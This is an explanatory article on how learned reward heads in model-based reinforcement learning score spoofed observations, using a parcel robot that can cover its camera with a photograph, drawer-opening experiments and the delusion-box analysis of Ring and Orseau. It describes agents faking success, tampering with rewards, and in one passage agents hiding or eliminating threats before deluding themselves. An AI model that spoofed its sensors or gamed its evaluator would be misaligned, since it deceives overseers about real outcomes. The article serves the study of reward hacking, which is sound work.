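# How learned reward heads score spoofed observations that look like success

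## Reward heads, appearances and outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent with a reward, a number that represents how well the agent is doing at its task. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what an action would lead to, and uses those predictions to choose its actions. It usually learns to predict the reward as well, with a small network called the reward head that scores an observation or a predicted situation. Researchers use model-based agents to play video games and control robots.

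A reward head receives information about the world only through cameras and other sensors, or through a summary of their data, and an agent that can act in the world can often interfere with its own sensors. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. How a learned reward head scores such a situation depends on its inputs and training.

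### How the agent picks its actions

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a robot-control paper, describes TD-MPC, a family of agents for continuous control with a fairly simple structure. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state z, a list of numbers that is the agent's internal summary of its situation. A dynamics model f takes z and an action a and predicts the next latent state, z′ = f(z, a). The reward head R takes the same two inputs and predicts the immediate reward, R(z, a).

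The planner uses these networks to compare courses of action. It proposes a sequence of actions, applies f at each step, and adds up the rewards that R assigns, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Another network estimates the rewards after the last step. The planner does this for many sequences, starts on the one with the highest total, and soon plans again. During planning, the agent predicts states from the proposed actions without carrying them out or making new observations. A sequence of these predicted states is called an imagined rollout.

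Other agents learn in advance which actions lead to high predicted reward. One is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It trains a separate network, the actor, on imagined rollouts of 16 steps to produce actions that lead to high predicted reward. When the agent acts, the actor produces an action without searching. The actor can loosely be called a planner, because the reward head's scores determine which actions it chooses.

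Dreamer 4, a later agent in the same line, depends almost entirely on its reward head. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trained a world model on recorded video of the game Minecraft, then added a reward head fitted to the rewards in the recordings. They then improved the agent's behaviour entirely inside the model, where all rewards came from the reward head rather than the game. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it from recorded data alone.

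Some recent world models have no reward head. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes how they predict only future states, and how planning with them means searching for actions whose predicted result matches a picture of the goal. Agents that do have a reward head differ in how their latent state is trained. DreamerV3 trains it partly with a reconstruction loss, which penalizes failure to reproduce the observation from the latent state. TD-MPC and the Dreamer variant in *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) don't use a reconstruction loss.

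### States, observations and the parcel robot

The state s is the complete condition of the world at a given moment, including everything that no sensor picks up. The observation o is what the sensors deliver in that state, so o = O(s), where O is the observation function. Different states can produce the same observation. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the computer discards them. A person who reads a log without errors cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation.

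Suppose a stockroom robot has the task of putting a parcel on a shelf. Its only sensor is a camera, but it also keeps a record of the commands it sends to its motors. The stockroom contains a printed photograph of a parcel on that same shelf. The robot can move the parcel from the floor to the shelf, or it can fix the photograph over its lens.

The outcome is what actually happened in the task, which here is a success if the parcel is on the shelf and a failure otherwise. The appearance is what the camera shows. With the photograph over the lens, the appearance is a success but the outcome is a failure. An action that causes this is a spoof.

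The photograph is part of the state, and the camera still delivers an image of whatever is in front of it, so the observation function has not changed. Everitt and colleagues make this point about pictures held before a camera. But the image no longer depends on the position of the parcel, the one feature of the state that matters for the task. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, instead let the observation depend on the action as well as the state, and they count an action as manipulation if it exploits that dependence. The simpler convention is enough for the parcel robot, with o = O(s) and a state that includes whatever covers the lens.

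Training with a learned reward has already produced a spoofed observation by accident. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People compared short video clips of its behaviour, and a reward function was trained to predict their choices. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

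Appearance can also differ from outcome when nobody has tampered with anything. For *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 videos of real robots at work and separately labelled whether each condition of the task held and whether a given camera showed enough to judge it. More than a third of the single views gave only partial or insufficient evidence. None of the 27 learned evaluators they ran on the videos could report that the decisive view was missing. When the view showed nothing of the task, most of the evaluators that compared two frames at a time still reported progress. These evaluators score recorded footage rather than imagined rollouts, but they closely resemble a reward head that reads raw images.

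The history is the full record of past observations and the agent's own actions, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, and so on up to the present observation. A latent state can draw on all of it. In DreamerV3, one part of the latent state is computed from the previous latent state and the previous action, so it can carry information about earlier events forward. The other part also takes in the current image. The reward head reads both parts. A head that reads only the current image has much less information, so it matters whether the evidence against a spoof is in that image or only earlier in the history.

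### What could give a spoof away

Some spoofs leave traces in the current image, though finding them may take some skill. The edge of the print may show in a corner of the frame, the paper may reflect a lamp, or the shadows in the photograph may fall the wrong way for the time of day. *Some hacky ELK ideas*, a forum post on "eliciting latent knowledge" (the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally), concentrates on a very similar case, a screen in front of a camera, where the predictive model has learned signs of the trick that people don't know to look for. Similarly, OpenAI's judges did better once the scene contained white lines that made the trick easier to see.

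Suppose next that the photograph is perfect, so that every pixel matches what the camera would record if the parcel were really on the shelf. This is an exact spoof, meaning that its sensor readings are identical to those of some real success. If s₁ is the state with the parcel on the floor and the photograph over the lens, and s₂ is the state with the parcel on the shelf and the lens clear, then O(s₁) = O(s₂), and the current image can't distinguish them. The history still can, because it contains the frames in which the photograph approached the lens and the commands that moved the arm there.

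In a small simulated world from the paper by Everitt and colleagues, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. It can also step on a special tile that adds a fake diamond to its field of view. The paper compares the fakes to small pictures taped to part of the lens, which move with the agent. A fake diamond may look the same as a real one in a single frame, but the record shows that the agent visited the tile.

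Some spoofs can't be detected even from the full history of observations and actions. If a dummy box that looks identical to the parcel on camera stands next to it, the robot may put the dummy on the shelf. The history then shows that the robot saw two boxes, took the left one, set it down, and saw a box on the shelf. Every image and motor command would have been the same if the left box had been the parcel. A success and a failure therefore produce the same full record, not just the same final image. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a research note from the Alignment Research Center, mentions a similar case alongside tampered cameras. The task there is to keep a diamond in a vault, and someone replaces it with a fake.

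Which category a trick falls into depends on the sensors. If the two boxes differ in weight, a scale in the gripper would leave evidence of the dummy in the history. A second camera on the wall would show the print hanging over the first camera, so even a flawless photograph would leave a trace in the current observation.

### Rewriting the reward, and misjudging an accurate image

A robot could also get a high number by changing the number itself or the program that computes it. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. One of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could use to set its score directly. The parcel robot would do the equivalent if it overwrote the file that stores its reward head so that the head returned the maximum for any input, even though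 its camera would still show a parcel on the floor.

Reward function tampering has a remedy that does not carry over directly to spoofing. Everitt and colleagues trace it to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the planner scores every simulated future with the agent's current reward function. The robot then gains nothing by rewriting the head, because the current head scores the predicted future, in which the parcel is on the floor. The photograph leaves the current head in use and its program intact, and changes only the head's input.

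A head can also give the wrong score when the image is accurate. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a learned reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, even though the camera showed the middle drawer staying shut. When the team trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. Robometer was good at telling successes from failures overall, with a score of 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its score for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54.

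If the parcel robot set the parcel on the wrong shelf in full view and the reward head scored this as a success, the score would be a misjudgement, because the image would show the outcome accurately. In a spoof, the image itself is misleading. Both problems can occur together, as when the edge of a spoofed photograph is visible and the head still scores the image as a success. An exact spoof leaves no such clue in the current image, so a head that uses only that image does not misjudge it by scoring it as a success.

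### The score of the photograph

Suppose, using invented figures, that the head assigns a reward of 1 to every step at which the parcel is really on the shelf and 0 to every step at which the robot has plainly failed. Let γ be 0.997, the value in DreamerV3. Carrying the parcel to the shelf takes 40 steps and works nine times out of ten, while covering the lens takes 5 steps and always works. If the head assigns a reward of p to each step with the lens covered, then over an unlimited future the expected discounted reward is 0.9 × γ⁴⁰/(1 − γ), or about 266, for carrying the parcel and p × γ⁵/(1 − γ), or about 328p, for covering the lens. The planner therefore covers the lens whenever p is greater than about 0.81. The photograph can score lower than a real success and still be chosen, because covering the lens is quicker and more reliable.

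The value of p for a given head design may depend on whether the head reads the image or a latent state, what the latent state has kept from the history, and what rewards the designers attached to the head's training examples. If p is too high, what would have to change in the agent's sensors, latent state or training for the covered lens to score lower than the parcel on the shelf?

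## Heads that score the current observation

A reward head that reads only the current image gives a perfect photograph of success the same score as success itself. In the example with the covered lens, this makes p equal to 1, above the 0.81 at which the planner chooses the photograph. This result depends on the photograph being perfect, but in most of the recorded cases the head or the human judge missed a visible sign of the failure.

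### The equal-score argument

If the head's only input is the current observation, it scores a state s as R(O(s)). The observation is the same with the perfect photograph over the lens (s₁) as with the parcel on the shelf (s₂), so R(O(s₁)) = R(O(s₂)), regardless of the amount of training data or the size of the network. Adding an encoder before the head makes no difference as long as the encoder also takes only the current image, because it maps equal images to equal latent states. The head in TD-MPC also takes the action as input, but the actions match too if the robot stands still in both states.

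Training settles what the shared score is. The usual penalty is the squared error between the head's output and the reward attached to each training example. Take all n examples that show the same image o, with rewards r₁ to rₙ and average r̄. If the head outputs x for that image, its mean squared error is

(1/n) Σ (x − rᵢ)² = (variance of the rewards) + (x − r̄)².

The head can't affect the variance, and the other term is smallest at x = r̄, so given enough data the head converges on the average training reward for that observation, E[r | o]. If successes are rewarded 1 and failures 0, this average is the share of successes among the training examples that look like o. Camera images almost never repeat pixel for pixel, so in practice the network averages over images it treats as similar.

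The planner then weights each image's score by the probability that a plan produces it. If failures that look like failures score 0 and the image of a parcel on the shelf scores v, a plan's expected score is v times the probability that it ends in that image. The calculation does not include where the parcel actually is. Even with a flawless world model, the planner compares plans by how reliably they produce the image of a parcel on the shelf.

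### The parcel example in numbers

In a hypothetical training set, 500 episodes end with an image of a parcel on the shelf. In 495 of them the parcel is there, and in the other 5 a flawless photograph covers the lens. The designers label each episode by checking the shelf, so the head learns to score the image at 495/500, or 0.99. For simplicity, only the final image counts and time plays no role. Carrying the parcel to the shelf produces this image 80% of the time, and covering the lens produces it 95% of the time. The planner scores carrying at 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792 and covering at 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.941, so it covers the lens.

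To train the head against the trick, the designers stage 500 more episodes with the photograph and label them all failures. The head now has 1,000 examples of the same final image, 495 of them successes, so its score for the image falls to 0.495.

| Plan | Chance that the parcel reaches the shelf | Score with 5 spoofs in the training data | Score with 505 spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the parcel | 80% | 0.792 | 0.396 |
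| Cover the lens | 0% | 0.941 | 0.470 |

Both scores have halved, but their order is the same. Any positive v would give the same order, because the ratio of the scores is always 0.95 to 0.80. Every label in the data was correct.

The extra labels can even make the robot stop doing the task. Suppose it can also leave the parcel at the foot of the shelf, which always works and earns a reward of 0.5 because the designers count it as half a success. This plan is the worst of the three when the data contains 5 spoofs but the best when it contains 505, so the robot then stops both putting parcels on the shelf and faking it.

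If covering the lens with the photograph worked only 70% of the time, the planner would carry the parcel, but only because carrying it was more reliable. The head would be no better at telling the photograph from the real scene, and with a little practice the robot could make covering the lens the more reliable option.

### Spoofs that leave a trace

When a robot arm pushes a photograph in front of a lens, the resulting image will probably be imperfect. Suppose the edge of the print shows in 450 of the 500 staged episodes. No real success shows this edge, so the head can learn to score those images at 0. That leaves 495 successes and 55 spoofs that all look the same, and the head scores their image at 0.9. Carrying the parcel is now worth 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72. Covering the lens carelessly is worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.09, because the edge shows in nine attempts out of ten. The correct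 labels now lead the robot to carry the parcel.

But the planner can also vary how it holds the print. If some grip hides the edge nine times in ten, covering the lens is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77, which is again more than 0.72. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, without representing hiding or deceiving, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the head is wrong about it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the head scores wrongly. The designers can label the careful placements too, and the head will learn whatever trace those leave. If this continues until the remaining placements leave no trace in the image, the equal-score argument applies in full.

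*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes a spoofed success in the dungeon game NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and it appeared to succeed in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. In fact, the agent was staying on the first level and looking for a yellow mold to kill and eat. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, which changes every monster's appearance from one step to the next, so eventually a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle. The game environment's success check was a fixed rule rather than a learned head, but it relied on the displayed character, so it counted the hallucinated Oracle as the real one. A check that used the history could have rejected it, since the agent had never gone downstairs. Earlier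 algorithms had not found the trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

A spoof can also reduce the agent's later rewards. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that discovered a recipe book glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted, and the reward function counted it. The item was useless, so the agent never progressed to making a pickaxe. A version of the agent with better early training in real crafting did not come to rely on the glitch, perhaps because it could already earn the larger rewards that require working tools. A planner that adds up future rewards will also account for this loss if later rewards depend on the real outcome. For the parcel robot, this helps only if the next task cannot be faked with another photograph.

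### The robot hand of 2017

In an early case of a learned reward failing because of the camera's point of view, a simulated hand only seemed to grasp an object. OpenAI's program learned the reward function from people's choices between clips, and it repeatedly collected more comparisons where its predictions were least certain.

The judges saw the scene from only one side and chose the clips that looked like a grasp, so even a reward head given the complete state would have learned from their choices to value the wrong position.

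The white lines that OpenAI added to the scene changed the observation function O so that the two positions of the hand no longer looked alike to a person. OpenAI presented this as a fix for one problem, and other ambiguities would have needed their own cues. There was also little human checking compared with the amount of training. For a backflip, a different task in the same project, the person gave about 900 judgements in less than an hour while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

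### False successes from vision-language models

Robotics researchers now often use a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, in place of a reward head built for one task. They give it a video and an instruction and ask whether the robot has succeeded, or how far it has got. Most of these models read several frames rather than one. The equal-score argument applies to clips as it does to single images, so two identical clips with the same instruction get the same score. In most reported failures, however, the clip showed that the task was unfinished and the model still scored it as a success.

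In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a nut-assembly task using only yes-or-no verdicts from Qwen3-VL, an openly available model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. For a second task, moving a can, they cut three expert demonstrations into clips that started at the beginning and stopped at different points. The model correctly classified every finished attempt as a success, but it also classified 26.1% of the clips that stopped too early as successes, sometimes when the arm had only just picked up the can.

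Training can steer an agent towards such errors. If the model scores clips of the same kind in much the same way, a behaviour that ends in a kind of clip it misjudges will earn the reward nearly every time. An average error rate of 26.1% can therefore become a rate close to 100% on the behaviour the agent learns.

To reduce the errors, Gumbsch and colleagues had another vision-language model rewrite the instruction up to 100 times, keeping each version that did better on the demonstrations. They gave correct rejections 100 times the weight of correct acceptances. The false-positive rate for the can fell to 0%, but the share of real successes that the model recognized also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Some of the winning instructions were odd, including one that called a blue stick red, which apparently suited the way the model represented the scene. When a real robot arm had to put a lid on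 a pot, its success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and roughly equal to its rate with a hand-defined success criterion.

That is a real improvement, but the 0% applies to clips from three expert demonstrations, none of which contained a trick. A model that has become strict enough to reject 31.2% of real successes would reject exact copies of them at the same rate, so both scores would fall, as with the extra labels in the parcel example.

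Larger general-purpose models had the same problem. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) let robots learn from scratch with rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. The robots quickly found behaviours that earned high predicted rewards without achieving the goal. Across 40 tasks, Schroeder and colleagues report success on fewer than 10 with the general models and on 24 with SOLE-R1, a much smaller model that they trained to describe what had changed between frames before giving a score. Its training data included demonstrations that they had deliberately spoiled by inserting random actions or reversing part of a video.

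The false positives probably arise partly because the training data contains too few failures. Most robot video datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, as Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboReward*. They created artificial failures by pairing a video with an instruction it did not fulfil, or by cutting the video short. The resulting model, RoboReward-8B, scores a whole episode from 1 to 5. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million recordings, many of them of failed attempts. Nobody had to label how far each failed attempt got, because the model learned progress and success from demonstrations and was otherwise trained to pick the better of two videos, a comparison that is easier to label.

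Robots do seem to perform better when trained with more accurate reward models. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with reward models of varying quality and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on unseen episodes and the robots' performance. They concluded that accuracy on a fixed set of recordings is a useful guide to how well a reward model will work in training. The drawer experiment shows how this measure can miss a specific error.

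### The wrong drawer and the wrong cube

In October 2026 Luo and colleagues tested Robometer and RoboReward-8B on the cabinet task. The simulator recorded what happened, independently of the camera. Success meant opening the middle drawer at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the researchers counted a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled it more than 20 mm further and did not complete the task. The robot used a policy, a network that produces actions directly, without a world model or planner. Training adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

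The policy started with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-object failures. The table gives the changes after training in percentage points, with 95% intervals of roughly ±3 to 5 points. The row for re-rendered images is for a repair described later.

| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
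| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A developer who checked only the success rate and the overall AUROC would have missed how poorly Robometer told successes from wrong-object failures. The AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.85 overall but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures. Those made up just 72 of the starting policy's 424 failures. In most of the other 352, the robot had made little progress, and the AUROC against that group was 0.914. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by their share of the failures (0.83 × 0.914 + 0.17 × 0.539 = 0.850).

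Luo and colleagues then kept the recordings and changed the instruction. When the new instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores fell to almost zero. When it was to open the top drawer, Robometer's average score was higher for recordings in which the robot had opened the middle drawer (0.747) than for those in which it had opened the top one (0.602). The scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness.

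The images are accurate, but the reward model scores them incorrectly. The experiment is therefore evidence about how optimization affects scoring errors, but it does not test exact spoofs.

### Which errors grow

The training method rewards high scores and penalizes departure from the policy's original behaviour. In an idealized form, it maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. The best solution has a known formula. If π₀(τ) is the original probability of an attempt τ and r(τ) is its score, the new probability is proportional to

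π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β).

Training weights each attempt by its score, and a small β makes the differences in weight larger. When training pressure is weak, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all attempts, so it can become more common without scoring higher than success.

In the drawer task, successes had an average Robometer score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. As a rough illustration, if every attempt had the average score of its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to about 30%, wrong-object failures would rise from 14% to about 23%, and other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Using the actual scores of individual attempts, Luo and colleagues calculated increases of 9.7 points for successes and 7.2 for wrong-object failures.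 The measured increases over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2. An exact match was unlikely because the formula only redistributes behaviour that the policy already shows, while training also creates new behaviour.

Under strong optimization pressure, the highest scores matter most. In a more restricted version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed sources of random variation for the policy. It settled on the ones with the highest scores, and in one run wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would have noticed this drop in the success rate, but under milder training the success rate rises and doesn't reveal the problem.

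The stacking task was a harder test of the formula because the researchers made their predictions before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube of nearly the same red beside it. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so it sometimes stacked the wrong cube instead of the right one. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. This bias helped or harmed training depending on where the right cube stood. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase if the second cube stood in the higher-scoring position, and the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes changed places, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero and successes rose to 88%.

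The amplification also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained drawer policies on a physical arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials with the original policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

These results suggest a test that developers can run before training with fairly little work. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes and check whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The test was correct in all nine studies where researchers applied it, and in seven of those they made the prediction in advance. It works only if someone knows which failure to look for and the starting policy sometimes produces it. For example, the test would not detect the photograph problem if the starting policy never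 covered its lens.

### Scoring a corrected image

The repair that worked removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program restores the state at each of the eight moments that Robometer sees, puts every object the instruction does not name back where it started, and renders new images for Robometer to score. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer closed, so the attempt looks like a failure. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes changed little.

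Training on these scores gave almost the same results as training on the simulator's own record. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the robot no longer stacked the wrong cube, and successes rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, wrong-object failures came to 10.8%. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the correction itself. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because most successful attempts nudge another drawer slightly.

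When the head scores the original images, an exact spoof gets the same score as the success it copies, so the formula multiplies the frequency of both by the same factor. If one in a hundred apparent successes is fake before training, one in a hundred would still be fake afterwards, though real and fake successes would both be more common. The formula assumes the policy can choose how each attempt turns out. In practice, a trick that works more reliably than the task would make up a growing share of apparent successes, and a planner with no penalty for changing its behaviour would choose the trick.

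Re-rendering could in principle work against the photograph too. In a simulated stockroom, the photograph is an object that the instruction does not name, so the program would take it off the lens, and the new image would show the parcel on the floor. The program would also put the dummy box back in its place, leaving the shelf empty. The same head would then score an image made with knowledge of the full state instead of O(s), and in that image the real success and the fake one look different. A robot in an actual stockroom has no stored state to restore, so the missing information would have to come from another sensor or from the history.

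## The delusion box and the proposal to reward beliefs

The parcel robot can fake a success only because the stockroom happens to contain a suitable photograph. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an agent would do if it could give itself any observation it liked. They compared four kinds of agent and argued that three of them would use this ability constantly and neglect their tasks. In the main reply, *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed basing an agent's reward on the state of the world it infers instead of on what it observes. A perfect photograph would then give the robot no advantage, provided that its beliefs include where the parcel is and the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

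### The box and the four agents

Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, but theorists use it to study what an agent with the best possible predictions and plans would do.

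The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The agent writes the program for d, so each of its actions consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action on the environment. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but at any step the agent can program it to output an exact spoof, such as an image of a parcel on the shelf, whatever the camera delivers.

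The four agents differ in their utility function, which assigns a value to each possible history, and in how they weigh later values against earlier ones.

| Agent | What it tries to maximize | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward that arrives as part of each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Outputs observations that meet the goal |
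| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Outputs something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use |

The knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories that were improbable beforehand, because they rule out the most hypotheses about the environment. The box is of little use for this because the agent wrote the box's program. Once the agent is sure that the box exists, it learns nothing about the rest of the world from the box's output, so it has to observe the actual environment to learn more. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave the same way.

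In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) points out that this argument depends on what the box can compute. If its programs could produce truly random observations, the output would never become predictable, and a knowledge-seeking agent might prefer the box to the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that knowledge-seeking agents may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But such an agent has no particular reason to put parcels on shelves, and Hibbard wanted a remedy that would work for agents whose goals people choose.

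### When the box pays

For the reinforcement-learning agent, Ring and Orseau compare two expected rewards per step. Let P(DB) be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box brings a reward of 1 if it exists and may bring nothing if it doesn't, so the expected reward per step for trying it is at least P(DB).

Without the box, the agent earns an average of r̄ in a world that contains one. In a world that doesn't, it can earn at most 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)). Trying the box is certain to be better once

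P(DB) > P(DB) × r̄ + 1 − P(DB), which simplifies to P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 per step from honest work will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9 per step, the agent has to be about 91% sure. These thresholds are conservative because they are calculated as if honest work would earn the full reward in a world without the box. If honest work earns 0.5 whether or not the box exists, being more than 50% sure is enough.

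In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) put a small computable variant of AIXI in a maze with a reward dispenser. One tile in the maze let the agent alter its own sensors so that every reward would read about 10¹⁶. The agent looked for the dispenser until the tile came within its planning range of six steps, then went straight to the tile. Afterwards every action gave the same reward, and the agent did nothing useful. Aslanides designed the maze to illustrate this behaviour, so the result demonstrates the argument more than it tests it.

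The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value. Let k be the length of the shortest series of observations that meets the goal, and l the number of steps the agent would need to meet it by acting on the environment. The box is worth at least P(DB) × 2⁻ᵏ and honest work at most 2⁻ˡ, so the agent uses the box once

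P(DB) > 2⁻⁽ˡ⁻ᵏ⁾.

Suppose the goal is five consecutive images of a parcel on the shelf, and honest work takes 40 steps. The threshold is then 2⁻³⁵, or about 3 in 100 billion, so almost any suspicion that the box exists would exceed it.

This figure is so small mainly because the value halves at every step. With the discount factor of 0.997 from the parcel example, the threshold is 0.997³⁵, or about 0.90. It falls to 0.81 if carrying the parcel works only nine times in ten. The earlier calculation for the photograph also gave 0.81, but there the uncertain quantity was the head's score p. If the robot's chance of covering the lens and the head's score are both uncertain, their product is compared with the threshold. A robot that is 90% sure it can cover the lens, with a head that scores the resulting image 0.95, reaches 0.855 and covers the lens. If the head scored the image 0.85, the product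 would be 0.765 and the robot would carry the parcel.

Hibbard remarks that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau mostly present them as "statements" supported by "arguments". They assume, for instance, that the agent has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as the argument needs. The general framework, in which an AIXI-like agent maximizes an arbitrary function of its history, also lacked a rigorous basis at the time. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) supplied one in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by proving that an optimal policy exists for a wide class of utility functions.

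### What a planner with a learned head has in common with them

The reinforcement-learning agent gets its reward through the same channel as its other observations, so the box can change the reward and leave the rest unchanged. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents this kind of interference as r = d(ř), where ř is the reward before the agent interferes and r is the reward it receives.

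*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares agents that use the delusion box to rats in a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, which pressed a bar to send current through a wire to the reward centre of their brains. A reinforcement-learning agent that uses the box is a precise analogue of these rats. An agent without a reward signal has no equivalent of the wire, but Hibbard regards the box as a natural way to extend the idea to it. A planner with a learned reward head is closer to a goal-seeking agent, whose utility is a function g(o₁, …, oₜ) of its observations, than to a reinforcement-learning agent. It receives no reward from outside while it plans, so a plan can get a higher score only by changing what the head takes in.

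The comparison with the goal-seeker is inexact. A designer fixes g in advance, whereas a head learns to score from examples and can make mistakes. The goal-seeker is also rewarded once, while a head usually gives a score at every step. And AIXI-like agents start with every computable hypothesis, whereas a learned world model has only its training data and what it generalizes from them.

The box argument applies to such a planner only if the world model predicts what the box does. If nobody covers a lens in the training recordings, the model may predict a dark image or no change, and putting the photograph over the lens will not raise the predicted reward. That protection is weak, because a single accidental covering during later practice could provide the missing evidence. Planning range matters too, as in the maze, where the agent ignored the tile until it was six steps away.

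The head must also score the faked input highly. If the spoof is exact and the head takes in only the current image, it will do so, by the equal-score argument. An imperfect fake may be unlike anything in the head's training data, and its score could then be high or low for no good reason.

Finally, the agent must be able to lose sight of the world without coming to harm. Ring and Orseau observe that the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still receive all other information, but the goal-seeking agent blinds itself because it has to replace its observations. In their first analysis, this blindness has no downside because nothing can harm the agent. They then consider an environment that can alter the agent's program. There the goal-seeking agent may pursue its goal honestly, or it may first look for a safe state in which to use the box, for example by hiding, eliminating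 threats or negotiating. For the parcel robot, a safe state might be its charging dock. If a flat battery would end the stream of high scores, the best plan could be to dock before covering the lens.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that when an agent and its reward function share observations, the agent's need for information partly offsets its incentive to fake them. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see where it is going. Adding a camera that only the reward head uses could therefore make tampering more attractive, even if it makes tampering harder.

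### Scoring the inferred state

Hibbard starts from the way people judge things they can't see. He believes that his dogs are resting happily in the kitchen because he can't hear them, and he values their happiness even though he can't see them. Watching a film changes what he sees, but it doesn't change his beliefs about the real world. He proposes basing an agent's utility function on its beliefs about the world too.

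The agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of observations and actions. The model has internal states, such as the position of the parcel, which the agent cannot observe directly. Let z be a sequence of such states that is compatible with the history. The designer gives each z a utility u(h, z), and the agent averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), with the sum taken over all z.

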